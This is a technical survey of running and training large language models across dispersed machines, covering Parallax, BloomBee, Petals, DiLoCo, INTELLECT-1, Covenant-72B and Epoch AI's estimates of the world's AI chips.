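T is the computing time, m is the average number of machines per copy, t is the average delay between machines, and α sets how much extra copies count. Suppose α is 1, T is 0.1 seconds and t is 0.05 seconds. One copy on two large machines scores 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Two copies, with three machines per copy, give a total score of 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8, so the scheduler chooses two copies.

It then shifts layers toward the faster machines. If two machines share 60 layers and one is twice as fast, the faster one gets 40 and the other gets 20, as long as the layers fit in each machine's memory.

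The second phase picks a route for each request. Every second or two, each machine publishes how long it currently takes per layer and how long messages take to reach the other machines. The scheduler looks for the fastest path that covers every layer once and in order, and the path may combine parts of different copies. Suppose a request has finished the first half of copy A. The second half of A is 10 milliseconds away, but it is busy and would take another 90 to process the request. The second half of copy B is 30 milliseconds away and would take another 40. The scheduler sends the request to B, which saves 30 milliseconds on every token.

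Tong and colleagues tested Parallax by running Qwen3-32B, at 16 and 8 bits, on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s in several data centers, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds. They compared Parallax with HexGen, an earlier system for mixed hardware that divides the model in a fixed way. Parallax completed 1.58 times as many requests per second on average and 3.6 times as many in the best case (0.40 for Parallax and 0.11 for HexGen). HexGen took 1.66 times as long to respond on average.

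These tests are weak evidence of performance on home computers, because data centers have steadier connections and a 10-millisecond delay is short. At 4 bits, Qwen3-32B would also fit on any one of the seven cards, so the experiment is better evidence about sharing work among many users than about running a model that no participant could hold alone. Gradient has since released the software, and PANews reported in October 2025 that it supports Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, but compatibility doesn't mean those models run at a usable speed.

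### How BloomBee reduces the traffic

BloomBee extends Petals for work that isn't urgent, such as processing a large set of documents. Chen, Duan and colleagues designed it to maximize total output rather than the speed of each session (*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, 2026).

With many sessions, bandwidth starts to matter. Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model from Meta, with 32 sessions at once on three machines, so each hand-off carried 32 tokens, or 416 KB. Communication took 18% of the time when the machines were inside a data center and 57% when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

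BloomBee's planner estimates the time for each hand-off as

delay + (sessions × bytes per token ÷ bandwidth)

and adds each machine's computing time. It then finds the division of layers with the lowest total. A machine with a very slow connection may get no layers at all, which removes its hop from the chain. The planner can also move the KV cache to ordinary memory, which makes room for more layers on each graphics card. On simulated 20 Mbit/s links, this let two cards do the work of three, and total output rose by 22% because there was one hop fewer.

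The software also divides the sessions into groups of 16, so the graphics card can compute one group while the results for the previous group travel. On the same slow links, this raised output by 40%.

The third method is lossless compression, which leaves every number unchanged. The first byte of each 16-bit number holds the sign, the order of magnitude and the two leading bits of the fraction, and its values repeat often, while the second byte looks almost random. BloomBee stores all the first bytes together and all the second bytes together, so that a standard compressor can find more repetition. In a sample from LLaMA-13B, this shrank the data to 46% of its original size, compared with 69% for the standard compressor alone. In the speed tests with LLaMA-30B, however, the method only reduced each hand-off from 416 to 313 KB.

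The table shows total output for 32 sessions of LLaMA-30B, in tokens per second. Helix is another system that plans routes over mixed hardware.

| Network | Petals | Helix | BloomBee | BloomBee, per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New Jersey and Canada, 280 to 643 Mbit/s | 89 | 66 | 108 | 3.4 |
| Simulated links of 20 Mbit/s | 38 | 46 | 67 | 2.1 |

The first row is the only comparison over real long-distance links, where BloomBee beat Petals by 21%. Its larger gains came on slow links simulated within one cluster. On simulated 500 Mbit/s links, ordinary decoding worked best for LLaMA-30B, and BloomBee turned off its special methods.

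The largest model in the BloomBee tests was LLaMA-65B, which ran on four machines with eight RTX 5090s in total. Current open flagships are far larger, with SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* listing DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. Kimi K3 is 16 times the size of the BLOOM model that Petals ran, 43 times the largest BloomBee model and 88 times the Parallax one. The main obstacle is that a larger model needs more machines, and each one adds a delay and can fail. Calculation per token is less of an obstacle, because Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token, while LLaMA-65B uses all 65 billion.

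### What raises the limit

Running many sessions at once makes better use of the machines. In the eight-machine example, 32 sessions could produce up to 80 tokens per second in total, but each would still get at most 2.5. At 14 KB per token, a 100 Mbit/s link can carry about 870 tokens per second across all sessions.

Speculative decoding speeds up each session, because the chain can check several drafted tokens in one pass. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025), also from Gradient, gives the delay saved per token as

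(N − 1) × t × (k − 1) ÷ k

where N is the number of machines, t is the delay per link and k is the average number of tokens accepted per pass. With eight machines, 50 milliseconds and four accepted tokens, that is 262 milliseconds. The formula leaves out the trip back to the first machine. With that trip included, the ceiling rises from 2.5 to 10 tokens per second. Four is a good result, though. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites speedups of two to three times, which would mean 5 to 7.5 tokens per second.

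Drafting and running many sessions get in each other's way, because every drafted token adds traffic, including those that the large model rejects. If we ignore computing time, Chen and colleagues' model implies that drafting helps only when the bandwidth exceeds

s × (c − a) × d ÷ ((a − 1) × t)

where s is the number of sessions, c is the number of candidate tokens sent, a is the number accepted and d is the number of bytes per token. With eight candidates, four accepted and a 50-millisecond delay, one session needs about 3 Mbit/s, but 32 sessions need 98. BloomBee sends larger sets of candidates and so needs faster links. With 32 sessions, drafting raised its output by 1% at 500 Mbit/s and cut it by 21% at 250, even though the software discarded the least promising candidates after the first machine.

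Shorter distances help most. With a 5-millisecond delay between machines, eight machines could generate at most 25 tokens per second, not counting computing time. But machines that close together are probably in the same region, where one power failure or one government could stop them all.

Software can't remove the network delay, because light in a fiber-optic cable takes about 20 milliseconds to cross the United States, and real connections are slower. An agent writing a million tokens would need at least 4.6 days at 2.5 tokens per second, or 28 hours at 10. AMD's four desktops in one room took 33 hours with a compressed Kimi K2.5. If the agent also read eight million tokens, sending them would add about two and a half hours at 100 Mbit/s.

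### Why experts are harder to spread than layers

A mixture-of-experts model can also be split by putting different experts on different machines. Data centers do this, but it works badly over long distances. Kimi K2.6 has 61 layers, and if all but one contain experts, as in Kimi K2, each token travels to its experts and back 60 times. At 50 milliseconds each way, those 120 trips take six seconds per token, compared with 0.4 seconds for the eight-machine chain.

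The traffic also grows. If all eight of a token's chosen experts are on other machines, each layer sends eight copies of the 14 KB and receives eight results. Over 60 layers, this is nearly 14 MB per token, about 120 times as much as in the chain. Each layer also has to wait for the slowest of its eight experts.

Block's *Mesh LLM*, an open-source program for pooling computers, avoids this traffic. According to its website, mesh-llm, each machine gets all the shared parts of the model plus an overlapping selection of experts. No data passes between machines, so a session can use only the experts on its own machine. In effect, each machine runs a reduced version of the model, which may be less capable than the original.

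### When a machine leaves

Volunteers' machines go offline without warning. If each one stays connected for 24 hours on average, a chain of eight will break about every three hours and a chain of 49 about every half hour. When a machine disconnects, the chain also loses the part of each session's KV cache stored on it.

Petals deals with this by having the user's computer save everything it sends to each stage of the chain. If a server disappears, the software finds another that holds the same layers and sends it the saved inputs, which the new server uses to rebuild the lost cache. The other servers don't have to repeat their work.

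Borzunov and colleagues tested this method on a small version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, split across four graphics cards. The table gives speeds in tokens per second for texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Share of hand-offs that fail | Restart from the beginning | Petals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.48 | 7.8 |
| 1 in 100 | Not finished within an hour | 2.2 |

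The four cards were in one computer, so the test did not measure how long resending data over the internet would take. In a 100,000-token Kimi K2.6 session, the saved inputs for one stage total 1.4 GB. Resending them would take about two minutes at 100 Mbit/s, and longer on the many home connections with slower uploads.

Recovery also requires a spare machine that already has the right layers. A new machine would have to download 75 GB in the eight-machine example, which takes 100 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. Parallax assigns new machines the layers with the least capacity and redistributes the whole model if some layers have no machine left. The scheduler needs less than 10 milliseconds to plan this for 256 GPUs, but the downloads would take far longer.

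Spare machines make the model available much more often. If each of the eight machines is online 95% of the time and they fail independently, all eight will be online together only 66% of the time. With two machines for every stage, a complete chain is available 98% of the time. If the two machines at each stage belong to different people, no single owner can stop the model by leaving. The spares double the hardware the group needs, though the group can use them to serve more sessions when nothing has failed.

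### Checking a stranger's work

A volunteer, or someone paid for computing time, might not run the layers as agreed. According to *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a machine's owner can cheat by using a smaller or more heavily compressed model, stopping early, or sending made-up results. In a chain, one bad result affects every later stage. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where safeguards designed for machines that each run a whole model fail when each machine runs only part of one.

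One way to check a machine's work is to repeat the calculation elsewhere and compare the results. Different chips or software produce slightly different numbers even when the owners are honest, so the check has to allow some error. A dishonest owner could try to stay within that margin. *DiFR* (2025) tested such a check on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Across varied hardware, it still detected 4-bit compression but sometimes missed the smallest deviations.

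Storing the intermediate results for later checks would take a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (2025) reduces them to a fingerprint of 256 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of their original size. Someone the user trusts still has to rerun the model to check the fingerprint.

VeriLLM makes the rerun cheaper. The checker has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, as in prefill, instead of generating them one by one. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost at about 1% of the original run. The saving is probably much smaller for agents that read far more than they write, because the checker has to repeat the reading too. The same machines generate and check answers, and they cannot distinguish new work from a check, which makes it harder to behave well only when someone is checking. The system still needs most checkers to be honest.

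Cryptographic proofs would not need that assumption, but *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that they take minutes per query for large language models. Proving every answer would make an already slow chain impractical.

None of these checks protects the user's privacy. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in Petals, where other people's machines process the user's data.

### Prefill and decode in separate data centers

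Companies can avoid most of these problems by having one data center handle prefill and send the finished KV cache to another, which handles decode. The cache crosses the long link once per request, instead of a message crossing several links for every token.

Newer model designs have made this practical by shrinking the cache. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that eight H200s running MiniMax-M2.5, a model with conventional attention, produce about 60 Gbit/s of cache when reading 32,000-token texts. Moonshot's internal trillion-parameter model, which has a design similar to Kimi K3's, produces about 3 Gbit/s. The paper calculates from measured speeds that a two-site system would use 13 Gbit/s of a 100 Gbit/s connection.

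*PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro across two sites. The first had 344 H100s and the second had 256 H200s, with two dedicated 10 Gbit/s lines between them. The test used the statistics of real agent sessions, in which the system had already processed 90% of the input on average. The second site kept the cache for that part, so the first usually had to send only the rest of the cache.

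Some requests still had a lot of new text, and in a test at full load the slowest 1% of transfers took about 19 seconds. To reduce the user's wait, PDD has a small group of processors at the first site start writing the answer while the cache is in transit. They then send the second site only the words written so far. The second site recalculates the cache for those words, which takes about 0.3 seconds for 100 tokens, and continues the answer. Nine out of ten users saw the first word within 9.8 seconds, compared with 18.3 seconds without this method.

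Once an answer started, it typically arrived at about 22 tokens per second. The system handled 11.5 requests per second, while a single site with 704 H100s handled 9.0 at a slightly higher cost. Much of that gain probably came from using H200s for decode, since they read memory faster, rather than from the distance between the sites.

PDD ran a model 25 times as large as BloomBee's largest, and each session ran more than six times as fast as BloomBee's did with LLaMA-30B. But PDD needed 600 data-center GPUs and a private line, and it assumes that the two sites can trust each other. Each site holds complete copies of the weights, so if one burned down, the other could probably keep the model running after some software changes. An operator that controlled both sites could still shut the model down everywhere.

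## INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and training over long distances

A finished model can keep running for years without further training. But newer models would soon overtake it, and it would have no information about later events unless someone supplied it as text. All the dispersed setups described so far depend on organizations with large data centers to train new models and publish the weights. If those organizations stopped, everyone else would need a way to train replacements on the machines they had.

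Training a model over the internet is possible, but on a much smaller scale than in data centers. The largest model trained from scratch this way appears to be Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. On standard tests, it does about as well as an open model that Meta released in 2023.

### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

In each training step, the model predicts the next token at every position in a large batch of text. The computer measures the average error, called the loss, and calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly, and the next step begins with a new batch.

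Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes the main ways to divide this work. The simplest is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. To keep the copies identical, the machines must exchange their full gradients at every step before changing their weights. Each gradient contains one number for every parameter in the model.

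Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With 63 million tokens per batch, training takes about 235,000 steps. A typical home connection uploads 60 Mbit/s. If each number takes 32 bits and crosses the connection twice, the time per step is

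2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbit/s ≈ 8 days

and the whole run takes about 5,000 years. That is for communication alone, and it assumes that each home has a computer able to hold the model. Even a 10 Gbit/s business line would need about 30 years.

### DiLoCo, or exchanging updates less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023. It divides the hardware into groups, each of which holds a full copy of the model and has fast links inside it. A group can be a single server or a whole data center. One round of training works like this:

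1. Every group starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. Group i ends up with the weights θᵢ.
3. Each group calculates how far its weights have moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The groups average these differences to get the pooled update, Δ.
5. In the outer step, every group applies the pooled update to the old weights and starts the next round from the result.

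The outer step usually includes momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds:

v_new = μ × v + Δ

θ_new = θ − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here v is the movement accumulated so far, μ is the fraction of it that carries over (often 0.9), and η is the outer learning rate, which sets the step size.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and three groups move it to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.47. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, and their average is 0.04. With η at 1 and no momentum, the new weight is 0.46, the average of the three results. Momentum moves the weight further if recent rounds pushed it in the same direction.

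The groups now communicate once every H steps, so the traffic falls by a factor of H. With 500 local steps, Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years would fall to about ten. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested values of H up to 300 in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Except when exchanges were very frequent, the loss rose with H, but it rose less in larger models.

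Local steps alone are not enough for training over home connections. Charles and colleagues also simulated training a 671-billion-parameter model on data-center hardware. To keep the processors computing half the time, ordinary training needed 324 Gbit/s between sites. DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 1.7 Gbit/s, which is still almost 30 times the bandwidth of Epoch AI's home connection.

### Compressing the updates

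The groups can also send fewer bits per number. At 4 bits instead of 32, the ten years in the example would shrink to a little over one. Google researchers tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). Compared with 16-bit updates, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09%, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%.

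Another option is to send only the largest changes. On its own, this would keep discarding small changes that add up over time. Error feedback prevents that by saving whatever a group did not send and adding it to the next update. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines both ideas with DiLoCo's local steps. In each round, a group calculates

u = β × e + Δ

s = Q(top(u))

e_new = u − s

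where Δ is the group's own difference for the round, e is what it has left over from earlier rounds and β is the share of the leftovers it keeps (0.95 for Covenant-72B). The function "top" keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, Q rounds them to a few bits, and s is what the group sends. All groups then update their weights with

θ_new = θ − α × (average of s over all groups)

where α is the outer learning rate. The table shows two rounds with four weights, in which the group sends only the largest entry. For simplicity, β is 1 and there is no rounding.

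| Weight | Change in round 1 | Sent | Left over | Change in round 2 | Total | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| B | 0.04 | – | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| C | −0.01 | – | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | – |
| D | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | – |

The group sends nothing for weight B in the first round, but the change reaches the other groups a round later.

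For Covenant-72B, the software divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 numbers from each. Each number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Using 2-bit values failed in Google's test but worked here, probably because error feedback adds the rounding errors back in later rounds.

### Exchanging and computing at the same time

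In basic DiLoCo, the processors wait while the groups exchange updates. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times. In the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's experiments, each group sends one of 24 fragments at every step, keeps training, and receives the combined result two steps later. The connection carries a steady stream instead of a burst every 24 steps, and the processors don't have to stop if the link is fast enough. The result is slightly out of date when it arrives, but short delays barely affect the model's quality.

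### Splitting the layers between machines

All of these methods require every group to hold a complete copy of the model, and training a model takes more memory than running it. AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two extra numbers for each parameter. At 16 bits per number, a 72-billion-parameter model and its optimizer need at least 432 GB, far more than any gaming card has, even before counting the gradient and other working memory.

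The alternative is to divide the layers between machines, as Petals does for finished models, and send the gradients back along the same chain. Network delay matters less in training than when a model writes an answer, because a machine waiting for one part of the batch can work on another.

Larger models are also easier to split in this way. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent for each token but quadruples the arithmetic, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. A method called SWARM uses this property and reroutes work when machines fail. The company Pluralis Research has cut the traffic by a factor of up to 100 by restricting the form of the results that machines exchange. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers' machines. This approach suits ordinary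 people's hardware best, but the models trained with it are much smaller than Covenant-72B.

### INTELLECT-1

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 companies and individuals contributed servers with eight H100 accelerators each. Up to 14 servers worked at once, spread over North America, Europe and Asia.

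The servers used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit updates, which together cut the traffic by a factor of 400. The local steps took 38 minutes. The exchange time depended on where the servers were.

| Location of the servers | Median time per exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 minutes | 96% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 86% |
| Three continents | 7.8 minutes | 83% |

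Epoch AI rounds the longer exchanges to 7 minutes. Connections between the servers ran at 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s, well above the 60 Mbit/s in Epoch AI's example, but their speed sometimes dropped for no apparent reason. The software kept measuring the connections and rearranged the servers into a ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible.

Servers could join or leave during training, with some disruption. When a new one joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current weights. Servers could also join without a pause, but the team preferred to pause because it was safer, having seen brief jumps in the newcomers' loss. When four of 12 servers dropped out at once, training became less stable and the team went back to a saved copy.

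INTELLECT-1 was about as good as early open models of similar size. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's first LLaMA models, also trained on about 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and both LLaMA models scored above 78%. The models were trained on different data, so these scores don't show how much of the difference is due to DiLoCo. By the end of 2024, leading models had been trained on more than ten times as much text.

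### Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect decided who could help train INTELLECT-1, whereas anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed during the run. Each round used updates from up to 20 participants, and 16.9 on average. The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, the equivalent of a data-center server, which few individuals own. The system was small even though its machines had many owners. With the minimum of eight each, an average of 16.9 participants would have had about 135 accelerators in total, fewer than the 144 in two of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

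Participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give these figures for connections limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, but a 70-second exchange is hard to reconcile with those limits. After compression, one update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, and each participant must download 19 others, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. The limits may apply to each of a participant's eight accelerators, which would allow the downloads to finish in about 75 seconds.

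If the limits apply to the whole server, uploading and downloading would take about 12 minutes per round, leaving 62% of the time for computing. Training would be slower but still practical.

An open run also has to deal with participants who cheat or make mistakes. A program called a validator tests whether updates lower the loss on small samples of text. It also checks whether an update helps more with the participant's assigned data than with other data. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's work and receives a negative score. The system scales updates to similar sizes so that no single participant can dominate the average. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round, which left several in reserve when others dropped out or failed the checks.

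The table compares the model's scores, in percent, with those of others that Lidin and colleagues tested in the same way. Consilience is an unfinished model that the company Nous Research is training over the internet with approved participants. K2 is from the research group LLM360 and is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Trained | ARC-Challenge (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (knowledge) |
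|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Over the internet | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Over the internet | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Over the internet | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data center | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data center | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

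Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B, although it was trained on little more than half as much text. It scores slightly higher on knowledge and lower on common sense. The chat version's results are more uneven. It beat K2's chat version on a set of difficult mathematics problems, 26.3% to 19.1%, but lost on school mathematics, 63.9% to 79.0%. Covenant-72B is more recent and may have benefited from better training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it does show that training this way did not ruin the model's performance.

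A few services could have interrupted the run. Participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and whoever ran the validator decided which updates counted. The system organized participants and rewards through the Bittensor blockchain. The finished model does not depend on any of these services, because Covenant AI, the company behind it, has published the weights under an open license.

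### INTELLECT-2 and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many machines than training from scratch. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems for a program to score, and each machine can do this without communicating with the others. The attempts are text, so sending them takes little data, but the machines must also download new weights periodically.

Prime Intellect used this approach for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train. The network improved an existing model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, rather than training one from scratch. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part.

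In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, all machines wait for the latest weights before they begin new attempts. INTELLECT-2 used an asynchronous version, in which machines can write attempts with outdated weights, often two to five steps behind. The machines can then keep working while new weights travel across the network.

The system also discarded problems on which all of a group's attempts earned the same score. If the model solves a problem in all eight attempts, or in none, the attempts don't show which approach is better. The network therefore had to generate more attempts for each training step, so the machines that generated them used four times as much computing power as those that adjusted the weights.

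Prime Intellect returned to a central cluster for its next model, INTELLECT-3, and again used asynchronous reinforcement learning, this time on a larger scale. Epoch AI sees the run as preparation for larger decentralized runs, since the same method can work over the internet. But the choice suggests that a central cluster was still more practical for a company that could get one.

### Larger open runs

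The total arithmetic in a training run is roughly 6 × the active parameters × the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and calculating the gradient takes about four more.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Marin's 2026 model | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

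Marin is an open research project that publishes its code and training logs as it works. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the project's largest run in September and gave December 1 as the expected end of the main training phase. The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters in total. The run takes about five times as much arithmetic as Covenant-72B, but it depended on a single foundation to donate the computing power.

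Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth as much arithmetic as training Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. The training methods might work at Grok 4's scale even if volunteers could never gather enough computing power to reach it.

### What each extra group costs

A run with more groups can process more text per day, but each group's copy of the model drifts in a different direction between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. With 10,000 groups, the factor would be about 6. This assumes that the factor is multiplied by 1.5 each time the number of groups grows eightfold. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the factor is 1.5^4.4.

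The estimate comes from experiments by Charles and colleagues, which covered only one, two, four and eight groups. In the models they trained, the penalty depended heavily on model size. Loss falls very slowly as computing power grows, so making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of computing power. The table converts differences in loss into computing power using the researchers' fitted curve, then extrapolates to 10,000 groups in the same way as Epoch AI.

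| Parameters | Loss with 1 group | Loss with 8 groups | Equivalent loss of computing power | Extrapolated to 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.482 | 3.621 | 2.3 times | 37 times |
| 550 million | 2.645 | 2.698 | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 2.4 billion | 2.317 | 2.351 | 1.35 times | 4 times |

Depending on the model, the same method gives anything from 4 to 37. The trend suggests the penalty would be smaller still for a frontier model, but this is uncertain too. Charles and colleagues' curves imply that four groups should catch up with ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters. In their tests, however, the loss with four groups was still 0.2% higher at that size, and 0.3% higher at 10 billion parameters. The researchers had predicted the best settings for these two models instead of searching for them, which may have made the results worse.

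Another problem with using 10,000 groups is that each would have far less work to do between exchanges. By the same study's formula, the best total batch size grows only about 23-fold when the number of groups rises from one to 10,000, so each group's share would be less than 1/400 of the batch used with a single group. The groups could process larger batches, but beyond a certain size, extra text in a batch adds little to training.

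More recent tests support only modest numbers of groups. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found no clear loss of quality between two and eight groups in a 2-billion-parameter model, but slightly worse results with 16. Covenant-72B worked well with about 17. The factor of 6 is therefore a guess about a range that nobody has tested, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. If 6 were right, a network could compensate by using six times as much computing power, which would be a large increase but not an impossible one.

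### One company, many sites

Large companies also train models at several sites, usually to get more electricity than one location can supply. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) calls this organizational decentralization, gives Meta's Llama 3 as its example, and describes INTELLECT-1 as community-driven. A company can build fast private links between its sites, and it doesn't have to check its own machines for faked results.

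Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical design for a 10-gigawatt training run. The design would put a data center next to each of 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that have 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the data centers.

The design uses ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange at every step, and relies on a very high-capacity network. Each training step for the hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model takes about five seconds, and the exchange is meant to add no more than a quarter of a second. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the cable. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, as much as 100 million of the home connections in Epoch AI's other example.

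That network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the computers in them. The system could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times as much as was used to train Grok 4. The exchanges would add at most five days.

This calculation describes an untested system, but companies have tried parts of it. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because several sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more links that can fail.

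Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth. It also addresses a weakness of earlier versions, in which all groups had to wait for the slowest one. A central program called the syncer collects fragments of the weights from whichever groups are ready. It can proceed with just one, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It then gives each group's contribution a weight of

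tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

where both numbers count the work the group has done since its last update. A group that has processed more text counts for more, especially if it did so in fewer steps.

In a test with two generations of Google's TPU accelerators, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time when training waited for all eight groups. Without any wait, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. With the short wait, the chips stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0%.

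The team also simulated a system with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. The figure for ordinary training was 58% when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure, and 27% when it could not. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these simulated failures had average scores within about one point of those from ordinary training without failures.

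In the most direct test of distance, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods, and about as fast as with all eight groups of chips in one data center. The paper notes that the comparison with conventional methods is somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. The comparison with a single data center is stronger evidence that distance itself need not slow training.

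Decoupled DiLoCo can also use spare chips for part of a run. In one test, extra groups of chips joined and left in a simulated daily cycle, and training took 38% less time for the same amount of arithmetic.

Losing one of the eight groups would leave the other seven training, but Google owns all the sites and could still end the run.

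## Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips

Training over the internet has so far used only small amounts of hardware. Its potential growth depends on how many suitable chips exist and who owns them, as does the number of copies of a finished model that could run outside large companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s. The largest data center had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total.

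### How the count works

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips to this unit by comparing the maximum number of 8-bit operations they can perform per second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Chip makers rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, company announcements and analysts' reports. It then estimates how the chips are divided among owners. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them.

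The count covers delivered chips, which may take weeks or months to start working. The ownership figures also leave out chips smuggled into China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia.

The total has grown quickly since December 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60-odd sites Epoch AI was tracking in July had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million, but some of the sites were still under construction, and the total is too high if the 12 million includes unfinished capacity. Epoch AI has also estimated that the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 15.7 million counted in December would have grown to only about 27 million by July, although the December count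 left out AMD's and Huawei's chips and may have been a few months out of date. The total in mid-2026 was probably between 30 and 45 million.

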